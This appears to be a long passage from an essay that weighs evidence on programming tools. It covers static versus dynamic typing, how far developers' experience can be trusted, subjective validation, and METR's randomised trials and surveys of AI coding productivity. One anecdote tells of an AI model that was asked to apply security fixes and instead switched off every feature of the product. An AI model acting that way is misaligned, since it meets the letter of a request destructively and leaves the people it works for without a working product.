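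It is also unclear how much agents benefit from types. In *In Support Of Shitty Types*, Armin Ronacher (2025) says he supports good type systems, but his coding agents did worse when he made them run TypeScript's checker. An agent would get the program working, discover the type errors late and use up much of its context window trying to fix them. Checking after every edit used even more. Agents did well with Go, a statically typed language with much simpler types. Ronacher was testing the models of mid-2025, but Luu's larger comparison in 2026 also found no clear advantage for either kind of typing. Developers may still be choosing TypeScript because they expect it to help their agents, though GitHub claims only "correlative evidence" that AI contributed to the rise.

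Microsoft owns GitHub, as heise online's *GitHub* notes, and makes TypeScript. GitHub also sells Copilot, an AI coding tool, so it benefits if people believe that AI and TypeScript work well together. This is a reason to want independent evidence for the explanation, though not to doubt the contributor counts.

Counts like these may soon measure programmers' preferences less accurately. Constantin (2026) reports in *GitHub Universe* that agents now start 40 per cent of pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub. If a developer asks an agent for a booking page without naming a language, the agent's choice may be counted as the developer's.

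### What adoption is evidence of

The best argument from adoption is that companies paid to add types and then kept them. Python ignores type declarations when it runs a program, so Dropbox could have switched off mypy at any time without its customers noticing, but it made the rules stricter. Stripe did the same with Sorbet. Engineers at both companies used the checkers every day for years, and the companies surveyed them regularly. If the checkers had mostly wasted time, somebody would probably have said so. Years of use are better evidence than an engineer's excitement on the first day, because the engineers have had time to get tired of the tool.

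However, Dropbox and Stripe already had millions of lines of code in dynamic languages. They compared adding types with carrying on without them or rewriting everything, and adding types may well have been the best of those options. A new company choosing a language can therefore learn little from their experience. Lehtosalo himself thinks Python is very good for the early and middle stages of a project. Both companies grew large with dynamic languages, and nobody knows whether they would have grown faster or slower with static ones.

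The number of companies that have added types is also weaker evidence for types if the companies copied one another. Stripe says that Microsoft and Facebook popularised adding static types to dynamic languages. Engineers at Eightfold, which has over four million lines of Python, write in *From zero to type-safe* that the challenge "wasn't whether to adopt type checking" but how to do it without slowing development. They may have been right to treat the question as settled. But if ten companies adopt types because two others recommended them, their decisions add little to the evidence from the first two. Their later experience would add more if they published it whether it was good or bad.

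Programmers may also adopt a typed language for reasons unrelated to how well types work. A company may choose TypeScript because many applicants know it, and applicants may learn it because companies ask for it. Microsoft pays people to develop the language and gives it away. Editor support, by contrast, is a real benefit of declaring types. But Lehtosalo points out that editors can use the declarations even if nobody runs a separate checker, so the popularity of editor support does not show that the checks are worth the trouble.

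Defaults may matter more than any of these. A team that chooses TypeScript after a week of debate and a team that accepts it as their framework's default both appear in GitHub's figures as TypeScript users, although only the first made a judgement about typing. GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* also describes habit and convenience as influences on people's choice of technology.

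Adoption figures for AI tools have the same problem. According to heise online, almost 80 per cent of new GitHub users try Copilot in their first week. That shows how easy GitHub has made it to start, but users can hardly know within a week whether a tool improves their work over a year. The share who keep using it would be more informative.

### Why neither side won

If either static or dynamic typing were better for every purpose, programmers would probably know by now. They have had nearly 70 years to notice, and they constantly change jobs and compare tools. Perhaps neither is better overall, and the right choice depends on the project.

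This argument is good evidence against an advantage as large as the excavator's, but weak evidence against a small one. Programmers could have argued for 70 years about a 10 per cent difference that none of them could see in their own work. Researchers might need nearly 800 people to detect a difference of that size reliably.

The argument also depends on people being able to switch once they know which option is better. Stripe could not easily leave Ruby even when its engineers wanted static types, so Ruby remains popular partly because of decisions companies made long ago. New projects are a better test of what programmers prefer because they have less old code to keep, but the choices there are mixed too. Stripe has been building new product systems in Java, while people starting AI projects mostly choose Python. Gazit says they do so because the best machine learning libraries are in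 Python, so their choice is not clear evidence that they prefer dynamic typing.

Disagreement among experts is harder to explain if one side is simply wrong. A programmer who is convinced that static types are better may have learned from many people who prefer dynamic languages, have decades of experience and have written good software. Those people may have had different problems to solve. A few skilled programmers who all know their code and test it thoroughly may lose little by leaving out types, but someone who advises inexperienced teams on software that has to last for ten years will keep seeing mistakes that a type checker could have prevented.

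Both will also tend to remember the projects that confirmed their views. A programmer who saw a failing project recover after adopting a method may recommend that method for life, even if the project would have recovered anyway. So it is more useful to ask what kind of project each programmer has in mind, which they often leave out, than to count how many respected programmers are on each side.

Statically and dynamically typed languages have become more alike. Python and JavaScript have gained optional static types, while C#, a statically typed language from Microsoft, added an optional dynamic type in 2010. Many teams no longer have to make a single choice for a whole program. They can add types to one file, see what the checker finds and stop if adding more is not worth the effort.

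This matters for the comparison argument's second premise, that programmers were reasonable to choose by experience. The premise is easiest to defend for optional type checkers, because a team can try one on its own code, look at the errors and easily stop using it. It is harder to defend for a company's first language. A founder who chose Ruby because it was quick to work with could see the benefit within weeks, but might not discover the drawbacks until hundreds of engineers depended on the code and it was too late to replace it.

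## When working experience is a reliable guide

Programmers get most of their opinions about tools from using them. Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird (2016), in *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering*, emailed about 2,500 people who worked on software at Microsoft, and 564 replied. Each rated their agreement with 16 claims about software on a five-point scale. The researchers then picked two claims each person had especially strong views on and asked where those views came from. People chose personal experience 1,033 times out of a possible 1,128, and almost always ranked it first. They chose their peers 674 times and research papers 257 times.

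Respondents mildly agreed, with a score of 3.75, that code in a statically typed language such as C# tends to have fewer bugs than code in a dynamically typed one such as Python. Many of them probably knew C# better than Python, because Microsoft makes C#.

The scores matched the research only loosely. Code review scored highest, at 4.48, and good evidence supports it. Coding standards, the rules a team sets for writing its code, scored 4.18, but the researchers found only one published study of whether such rules prevent bugs, and it showed little benefit. The claim that fixing a bug is riskier than adding a feature scored lowest, at 2.63, although earlier research supports it.

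Devanbu and colleagues also checked one belief against the records of two large Microsoft projects, an operating system and a web service, each with about 8,000 developers in more than 100 buildings. People on the web service tended to agree that teams spread over several places write code as good as teams in one place, while people on the operating system tended to disagree. After the researchers adjusted for each file's size, its number of changes and who had worked on it, location made almost no difference to the number of bug fixes in either project, so only the web service group's belief fitted its project. This does little to show that experience is a reliable guide, because the groups held opposite beliefs and the effect was near zero in both projects, so one group was bound to be right.

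An earlier study of Windows Vista suggests how the other group could have gone wrong. Parts of Vista whose developers did not work mainly in one building had 15 per cent more defects, but the difference vanished once researchers adjusted for the number of developers. Developers who noticed the extra defects could have wrongly blamed them on working in different buildings. Memory may also mislead people. Devanbu and colleagues suggest that a developer may remember one disastrous bug fix by a colleague and forget the ones that caused no trouble.

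Later studies have found more beliefs that the data do not support. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction* (2019) mentions the common belief that a bug becomes exponentially more expensive to fix the longer it remains in a program. A study of 171 industrial projects found no evidence of this. This matters for typing because one of the main arguments for static checkers is that they find mistakes early. Finding them early may still save money, but experienced people seem to have exaggerated how much. In *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering*, Shrikanth (2020) tested five old beliefs on data from 1,356 developers. The data clearly supported only one, that quality and productivity go together. The unsupported beliefs included some about programming languages.

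### When feedback teaches

Experienced people are also often right. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied experts whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about when to trust intuition, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) reports that they mostly agreed. They concluded that for intuition to deserve trust, the environment must be regular enough for some signs to predict what will happen, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

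Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. Stock pickers do not meet the first condition, because the price already reflects any public information that would help. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a consensus among researchers that decision-making expertise develops only under particular conditions.

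Confidence is a poor sign that someone has this expertise. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how well they would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his predictions were nearly worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Expertise can also cover only part of a job. Auditors, for example, may judge unpaid invoices well but signs of fraud badly.

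Kahneman and Klein were writing about quick judgements, whereas a team may spend weeks choosing a language. However, more time to think does not make up for a lack of feedback. A good programmer's opinion of a tool may therefore deserve trust only on the points where the programmer has had feedback.

| Claim | What the programmer finds out | When |
|---|---|---|
| The type checker caught a mismatch | Which line was wrong | Within seconds |
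| Types help me find my way around this code | Whether the editor led to the right function | Within minutes |
| Types make this program cheaper to maintain | The cost with types, but not without them | Over years |
| The agent's code runs and passes the tests | Which tests passed | Within minutes |
| The agent's code is secure | Often nothing, until someone finds a flaw | Months later, or never |
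| The agent saves me time | The time with the agent, but not without it | The same day |
| Relying on the agent weakens my skills | A gradual change with many possible causes | Over years |

Programmers also get far more practice with a type checker's results than with long-term maintenance. A programmer who runs a type checker 50 times a day sees about 11,000 results in a working year. Over a 40-year career, the same programmer could maintain eight programs in succession for five years each, with no untyped version of any of them for comparison. Someone who has maintained both typed and untyped programs has learned something, but those programs also differed in age, purpose and staff.

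It is easier to learn how AI tools affect a developer's speed than how type systems do. A developer can toss a coin before each task to decide whether to use an agent, then compare the times after a few hundred tasks, though few do this. The same experiment wouldn't work for type systems because a company can't switch its main program between Java and Ruby for each task.

Experience with either technology reveals little about effects that take years to appear. *Conclusion*, the closing lesson of an online course on software research, lists loss of skill and the maintainability of AI-written code among the long-term effects of AI that nobody has studied adequately.

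Quick feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Less seriously, a developer who comes to trust an AI agent could read its code less carefully, find fewer mistakes and so trust it more. Similarly, a programmer who worries about type errors in Python may write extra tests, then credit Python when the program proves reliable.

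### Experience that goes out of date

Someone who learned Java's type system 20 years ago can still predict most of what the checker will accept. Experience with an AI model loses its value much faster. Willison (2026) describes a team building a game that lets agents work with very little supervision. The developers said Anthropic's Fable 5 had made this possible and Opus 5.5, from the same company, wasn't quite good enough. Months of experience with Fable had not prepared them for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which they asked to apply the fixes from a security review and which made the product secure by switching off every feature.

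This mistake was obvious because the product stopped working. Outdated experience is a bigger problem when effects are slow to appear. If it takes five years to learn how well a model's code ages, and developers replace the model after six months, the lesson will be about a model they no longer use. Some of it may still apply, such as the value of small changes and careful review, but developers will have to guess which parts.

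Experience can be out of date on both sides of the argument. Bray (2026), in *GenAI and OSS opinion*, asks why anyone would rush in and risk getting locked into tools that will soon be out of date. But sceptics who gave up on earlier agents have outdated experience too. Bjarnason says the details vary from version to version while the fundamental problems stay roughly the same. That may be true of some problems, such as the same request producing different programs, but it is less plausible for the quality of the code.

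### Subjective validation

Bjarnason thinks that, beyond the problem of poor feedback, language models actively mislead their users through subjective validation, the tendency to accept a statement as correct because it has personal meaning. Psychics rely on this tendency. A psychic tells a client, "You are often too hard on yourself," which most people would say of themselves. The client thinks of examples from her own life and becomes convinced that the psychic knew something about her.

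Bjarnason first applied this idea to chatbots, whose answers he thinks seem more intelligent and more personal than they are. He then extended it to coding agents, arguing that a developer who tries one on their own project will feel the result is right because the project is theirs, and will mistake coincidences for effects of the tool. He thinks clever people can be more prone to this, because they are better at finding reasons for what they already believe.

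His essay cites no experiment on programmers, and the closest evidence comes from other tasks. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people word puzzles and told some of them that an adaptive AI system would help them. There was no such system, and the puzzles were equally hard for everyone. In two experiments, with 369 and 100 participants, people who believed they had help expected to do better, and their expectations remained higher after they had finished.

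Low expectations may not protect people either. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), researchers told participants to expect poor performance from an AI system. The system was fake, but participants still did better and responded faster when they thought they had it. This supports Bjarnason's view that scepticism is a weak defence. However, their performance did improve, so anyone who felt an improvement was mistaken only about the cause.

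*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) is less favourable to Bjarnason's argument. Participants again expected to do better with a sham AI, but afterwards they rated their own performance no higher than without it. Most still reported noticing some AI support.

*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), the study closest to the comparison with psychics, found that people who believed predictions based on astrology or personality were also more likely to believe an AI's predictions about their own behaviour. But a prediction about someone's behaviour is much like a horoscope, unlike a function that adds a delivery fee.

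Studies of AI coding tools fit part of Bjarnason's account. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review, found the most positive results when researchers asked developers what they perceived, and more neutral and negative results when they used objective measurements and statistical tests. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3 per cent of the developers surveyed said their productivity had increased. Logs from their editors showed that AI users typed and deleted more than non-users, but this does not necessarily mean they finished more work.

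Subjective validation is one possible explanation for the gap between perceived and measured benefits. Another is that developers call themselves more productive because the work is less tiring, which timing their tasks would not show. One result in the review also does not fit the comparison with psychics. Developers often reported benefits while judging the tool harshly, whereas Bjarnason says believers in psychics generally have only good things to say.

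Code also differs from a psychic's reading because it can be checked without relying on the customer's judgment. The psychic's client decides whether a statement fits, but a programmer can run `total(20)` and see whether it returns 25. Similarly, Bray (2025) writes in *My AI Angst* that he did not mind if an agent needed 25 attempts, provided the final code was correct.

In placebo experiments, researchers have convinced people that an invisible AI was helping them with word puzzles, but a developer would soon notice a coding agent that wrote no code. So subjective validation cannot explain why so many developers believe that agents produce working programs.

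Tests check only what their author thought of. If an agent writes both a function and its tests using a delivery fee of 5 when it should be 50, the tests will pass. Tests also don't show whether the design is good or whether the agent's explanation of a bug is right, and a fluent, confident explanation may well persuade people when it shouldn't. There is stronger evidence that developers can feel faster than they are, because randomised trials have compared the two.

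Bjarnason's grounds for rejecting the comparison with typing hold only if AI tools mislead people more than type systems do, and none of these studies tests that. Opinions about types can be wrong in the same way. Most of Prechelt and Tichy's volunteers called type checking helpful, although it had hardly changed their overall speed. Bjarnason's suspicion is still reasonable, because AI tools can hold a conversation and give persuasive explanations, which type checkers cannot do.

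### Ten programmers who agree

Even if one developer's experience is weak evidence, the experience of many might be strong. This was Bray's reason for believing the talented programmers he trusted, and Bjarnason rejected it. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached their opinions independently.

Suppose a programmer is twice as likely to report that a tool helps if it does than if it doesn't. Each independent report that the tool helps then doubles the odds that it does.

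odds after ten reports = odds before × 2¹⁰ = odds before × 1,024

If ten programmers independently report that a tool helps, and each report doubles the odds that it does, someone who started with even odds should now put them at 1,024 to 1. But if all ten share one bias, so that anyone who heard the first report could have predicted the other nine, the ten reports provide only as much evidence as one, and the odds are 2 to 1. If the ten belong to three independent groups, and the members of each group repeat one another, the odds are 2³, or 8 to 1.

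A reader's conclusion also depends on their starting odds. Someone who began at 100 to 1 against the tool would end at about 10 to 1 in favour after ten independent reports, but at 50 to 1 against if the reports shared one bias. Kahneman and Klein warn that weak, repetitive evidence tends to make people overconfident because it all points the same way.

Experiences that go unreported also matter. Suppose eight other programmers found that the tool did not help, and that each such finding is twice as likely if the tool doesn't help as if it does. The combined odds that it helps would be 2¹⁰ ÷ 2⁸, or 4 to 1. If those eight keep quiet, their colleagues will still think the odds are 1,024 to 1. Willison noticed an example in a news story. An Apple engineer who regretted the decline of hand-written code asked to remain anonymous to avoid trouble for criticising the company's embrace of AI. Willison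 thought that pressure from companies might be silencing an unknown number of people.

Commercial interests bias supporters of AI tools in the same direction. Bjarnason points out that Ptacek, whose essay Bray mostly agreed with, was an early employee of a hosting company that could benefit from the boom. In the same essay in which he trusts his friends' reports, Bray says hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of fear and desire are behind the promotion of AI. Critics can have commercial interests too, and Bjarnason has written a book warning about the technology, but there is far more money in supporting AI than in criticizing it.

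Ludic, in *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article on AI*, complains that enthusiasts were just as confident when they were copying code out of ChatGPT, a method they now admit was wrong. If people would praise the tools whether or not they worked, each report would multiply the odds by 1 instead of 2, and even a thousand reports would leave the odds unchanged. The complaint is fair to anyone who praised both methods equally, but many of today's users were not enthusiasts then, including Varda, who started as a sceptic.

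Favorable reports from people who dislike the technology are more credible, since they have less reason to exaggerate its benefits. In February 2026 Bray called himself an opponent of generative AI overall and agreed with Bjarnason about its effects on society. Even so, he had accepted most of a series of changes to his hobby project, Quamina, that Claude had written under the supervision of another programmer, Rob Sayre. Quamina became roughly twice as fast. Reviewing the changes took Bray about as much effort as reviewing a person's work, and he did not believe claims that AI makes developers ten times as productive. He called his results good but not conclusive.

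A computer can measure a program's speed, which matters because Bjarnason could answer that subjective validation would produce just such a converted sceptic. Sayre also said that he would never have bothered to write these changes by hand, and Bray thought the same of himself, so their claim doesn't depend much on guessing how long the work would otherwise have taken.

Experts on typing have more varied backgrounds. They have used many languages over several decades, and no investment boom gives them all a financial reason to hold the same opinion. Their reports are probably more independent of one another, although teachers, employers and popular companies spread opinions about types too. But these experts disagree, so their reports give little overall support to either side. The people Bray trusts may agree more about AI tools, but they use models from a few companies and work in an industry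 with a great deal of money at stake.

The independence of the AI reports also depends on the claim. When ten developers say that an agent wrote a working program, each has run different code against different tests, so a single shared bias is unlikely to explain all ten reports. The odds may not reach 1,024 to 1, but they should be much closer to that than to 2 to 1. When the same ten say that the agent saved them a third of their time, they have all guessed how long the work would have taken without it. If people tend to get that guess wrong in the same direction, ten reports could be little better evidence than one, even from honest people with no money at stake. Reports from ten programmers that types make their teams faster have the same problem.

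Bray has also written that the effect of anything on coding is hard to measure, so programmers rely on anecdotes and "the community's eventual consensus". That consensus will be more reliable if people give their opinions before hearing other people's, and if those who gave up on the tools say so too.

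## Randomised trials of AI coding tools

Researchers can test whether developers tend to err in the same direction when they estimate how long their work would have taken without AI. They time the work in a randomised trial and then ask the developers how much time they think the tool saved. METR knows of only one field experiment that included this question, its own trial of early 2025.

### Trials of the first tools

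In an early trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write an HTTP server (a program that answers requests from web browsers) as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed, finished 56 per cent faster. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues consider the task unlike most programming because it was very basic, the programmers could see the tests their code had to pass, and the model had probably learned from many similar programs.

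Field experiments at companies studied developers doing real work. Cui and colleagues combined three of these experiments and found that developers with AI produced 26 per cent more pull requests, although a developer who used to submit a feature and its tests as one pull request might submit them as two when using AI, which doubles the count without any extra work. Gambacorta and colleagues found that developers with AI produced 55 per cent more lines of code, but a model can easily use more lines to do the same job. Both teams tested models weaker than GPT-4.

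### Slower with AI, but feeling faster

Becker and colleagues at METR avoided this problem by fixing the list of tasks before randomly choosing which ones could involve AI. They recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split any that would take more than two hours. For each job, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI. If so, they could use any tool, or none if they thought AI wouldn't help. They recorded how long they spent on each job, including time spent on changes after another developer reviewed the code.

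The trial ran from February to June 2025. The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Prediction by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Prediction by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before each task | −24% |
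| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it. If AI had cut the time by 20 per cent, as the developers believed on average, the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it (119 ÷ 0.8). They had overestimated the time they would have needed without AI by about half. The experts' predictions were even less accurate, and averaging 88 of them did not help because most were wrong in the same direction.

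The measured result comes from a formula that adjusts for the difficulty of each task:

log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast without AI)

The variable AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI on the task and 0 otherwise. Allowing AI multiplies the expected time by e^b. Becker and colleagues found that it increased the time by 19 per cent, which corresponds to a b of about 0.174. The slowdown would have been 34 per cent without the adjustment for developers' forecasts, because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by those forecasts, which were made before the coin toss.

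The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent slower, so the trial is good evidence that AI didn't save these developers a fifth of their time, but weaker evidence that it made their work take a fifth longer.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9 per cent of their time checking and cleaning up the AI's output and 4 per cent waiting for it, and they were also idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of Cursor's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the code away and solved it by hand. A participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they often looked at social media while a prompt was running and stayed there long after it had finished, though they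 did this much less during the trial.

The developers were free not to use AI, so they could have avoided the slowdown. Becker and colleagues think they kept using it partly because they overestimated how much it helped. Some also found the work less tiring with AI, and 69 per cent continued to use Cursor after the trial. A developer might reasonably accept slower work if it is less tiring. That would explain why they kept using the tool, but not why they thought they had been faster.

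### Objections to the first trial

The slowdown may not be due to developers still learning to use the tools. Nearly all had used language models before, although only 44 per cent had used Cursor. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who had used Cursor, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference.

The only developer initially known to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor worked about 25 per cent faster with AI, which suggested that long practice might help. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. This developer had been slower with AI, and including their tasks reduced the estimated speed-up for experienced users to about zero. Two people are too few to settle the question, and METR accepts that much more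 practice might have made developers faster. Even if heavy users do work faster with AI than without it, part of the difference could come from their getting worse at working without it.

The tasks were also shorter than usual because developers had to split up the long ones. Both AI and experts tend to do better on small, well-defined tasks, so Becker and colleagues could not tell which way this affected the result. Familiarity with the work seems to have mattered more, since AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of tasks they knew best. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares changes) thought a task involving them would have taken three more hours without AI.

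Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large time savings on new projects or in unfamiliar code, so the trial does not contradict Varda's account of his OAuth library.

The developers were also a small and unusual group. People who relied heavily on AI may have stayed away because they didn't want to give it up for half their tasks. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* assumes that the effect of AI varies between trials as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, and estimates that the results of similar trials could range from 55 per cent less time with AI to 193 per cent more. The range depends heavily on that assumption, but it is a good reason not to apply the 19 per cent figure to another company's staff. METR says the trial is not evidence that AI fails to speed up most developers.

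The participants also could not learn much about how AI affected their own speed, because each completed only about 15 tasks. The participant who wrote about the trial reported a personal speed-up of between −200 and 40 per cent.

Recht (2025), in *are developers finally out of a job*, says the usual statistical analysis fails in METR's trial because it assumes that using AI on one task does not affect how long another takes. For example, a developer who lets AI write a feature may understand that code less well, and so need longer to fix a bug in it by hand the next day. That would make AI look better than it was. Developers also chose the order of their tasks after the tasks were randomly assigned, and might have done the ones without AI while they were fresh, which would make AI look worse. METR heard no reports of this but could not rule it out. These effects would have to be large to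 turn a real time saving of 20 per cent into a measured slowdown of 19 per cent.

The tools in the trial are long out of date. The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, and Anthropic alone has released many better models since then, so the 19 per cent figure is no guide to how coding agents affect anyone's work now.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 to measure newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported on it. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones took part, and METR had data on more than 800 tasks. METR again randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task.

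| | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero, so either group might have saved no time. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) warns against posts that present the 18 per cent as METR's new finding, because METR considered the data unreliable.

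The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

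Even with perfect random assignment, a trial can miss a large benefit if developers withhold tasks, because it measures only the tasks they submit. In an invented example, every developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI saves 5 per cent of the time on six of them and 60 per cent on the other four. If developers submit every task, the trial measures an average saving of 27 per cent. If half of the developers withhold the four tasks on which AI saves the most time, it measures about 19 per cent. If all of them do, it measures 5 per cent.

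This explanation assumes that developers can tell better than chance which tasks AI will help with most. They might be able to, even though they were wrong about its average effect in the first trial, because a developer can overestimate the saving on every task and still know which tasks AI suits best. If METR's developers knew this, the tasks they withheld were ones where AI would have saved more time than average.

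Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without it. If they abandoned the hardest ones, the tasks they completed without AI were easier than those they completed with it, which would again make AI look less helpful. Other problems could have affected the result in either direction. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and did not know how much time to record. Others said that the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, depended on whether they had AI.

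METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. This is a reasonable judgement, but it rests partly on what the developers told METR in conversation. The trial is only weak evidence of how large the change was.

As in the parachute trial, the people with most to gain tended to stay away. This problem is likely to get worse as developers find the tools more useful, because persuading them to work without AI will take more money and those who agree will be less typical. METR considered randomly choosing which developers, rather than which tasks, would get AI. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer enthusiasts would join if they might lose AI for everything. It would also take more participants to detect the same effect, because programmers differ widely in speed.

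Researchers can still recruit people to work without AI for a short time. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial that measured the speed and understanding of 52 developers. Those with AI finished slightly faster, but not by a statistically significant amount. They scored lower on comprehension, except when they used AI for explanations instead of having it do the work. This is early evidence on whether relying on agents weakens skills. Anthropic sells such a tool, but bias in its favour is unlikely to explain the lower scores. The trial cannot show what happens to an experienced programmer's skills over several years.

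### Speed and value

Surveys avoid the control group problem because nobody has to work without AI. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026, and published the results in May as *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*.

The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. But when METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected a difference, because people with AI take on extra jobs that would not have been worth doing by hand. It gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of data that would have taken far longer to build by hand but doesn't matter much to the project.

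In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, also from May 2026, METR distinguishes the effect of AI on old tasks, on new tasks and on value. An invented example shows how much these can differ. A researcher used to spend her whole 40-hour week on analysis. With AI, she does the same analysis in 30 hours and spends the other 10 building displays that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The displays are worth as much to her project as 16 hours of analysis.

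| What she compares | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Her old tasks, with and without AI | 40 ÷ 30 | 1.3 times as fast |
| Everything she does now, with and without AI | (40 + 80) ÷ 40 | 3 times as fast |
| The value of her week | (40 + 16) ÷ 40 | 1.4 times as much |

All three figures are correct answers to the question of how much AI helps her. An employer who hears "three times as fast" and expects three times as much useful work will be disappointed. The distinction also matters for trials. METR's participants chose their tasks knowing that they might have to do them without AI, so they probably left out some work they would have taken on only with AI.

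METR was also unsure whether to believe the answers. Its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR suspects they were more realistic because they knew about the first trial, but they may have overreacted to it or done different work. METR also examined seven people who claimed a tenfold or greater increase in value on at least two questions. Only two had public work to check, and METR was confident that both had overstated the increase. It was suspicious of two more and had too little information about another two. The seventh did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the claimed increase described the quantity of work better than its value.

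Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample could easily be unrepresentative. The median respondent said they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers rather than workers get most of the value of the work. Respondents also did not actually have to give up any salary.

The respondents also estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Developers in METR's first trial, which was under way at the time, were slower with AI but believed they were faster. The survey covered different people and used a different measure, so both results could be right. But the trial is a reason not to accept the survey's estimate without other evidence.

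### One model against another

METR tried another approach in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November. All participants used AI, but they were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. They each spent eight hours of active work on the same task, trying to speed up a program that gives a language model additional training.

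People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours. METR calls this a 1.8-fold speed-up (8 ÷ 4.4).

This design solves two of the second trial's problems. Nobody has to work without AI, so enthusiasts have little reason to stay away, and participants cannot withhold the tasks that suit AI best because METR sets the task. The design also measures how much a company already using AI would gain from a newer model, which may be what such a company most wants to know.

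The pilot cannot measure how much AI helps compared with working without it. People with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6, which is compatible with very different effects relative to no AI. If Opus 4.6 doubled people's unaided speed, Fable 5 made them 3.6 times as fast (2 × 1.8). If Opus 4.6 made no difference, Fable 5 made them 1.8 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed people down as much as the tools in the 2025 trial did, to 0.84 times their unaided speed, Fable 5 made them about 1.5 times as fast.

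Researchers could compare each new model with the one before it and multiply the results. But the first comparison would still need people working without AI, and small errors would compound. If five comparisons were each 10 per cent too high, the combined result would be 61 per cent too high (1.1⁵ = 1.61).

The 1.8 also doesn't mean the results were 1.8 times as good. Suppose people with the older model cut the program's running time from 100 minutes to 50 in the first four hours, then only to 48 by the end. A slightly better model that reached 48 after 4.4 hours would count as a 1.8-fold speed-up, even though its program would be only a minute or two faster than theirs at that point. METR's task also has a clear score that an agent can check by itself, unlike much of the work on a large project. METR describes the pilot as an unpolished note, and would need to test many more tasks to find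 out how general the result is.

*we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a different way to do without a control group. Experts estimate how long a task would take without AI, and researchers then time people doing it with the latest tools. For example, a basic program for running JavaScript might take 80 hours to write without AI. Testing a new model on 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI would cost around $10,000. This is much cheaper than paying people to do the work without AI, but the time without AI is again a guess, and METR's developers got that figure wrong. The method would be more convincing if the estimates came from records of similar work done before AI.

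METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&amp;D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) approaches the question from inside a company instead.

### What developers can and cannot report

The first METR trial relied on developers' own reports to measure how long each task took, and these reports turned out to be accurate. On tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 24 per cent by the developers' figures and 25 per cent by the length of the recordings. The developers also predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual times, which would be 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was about 0.6 both with AI and without it.

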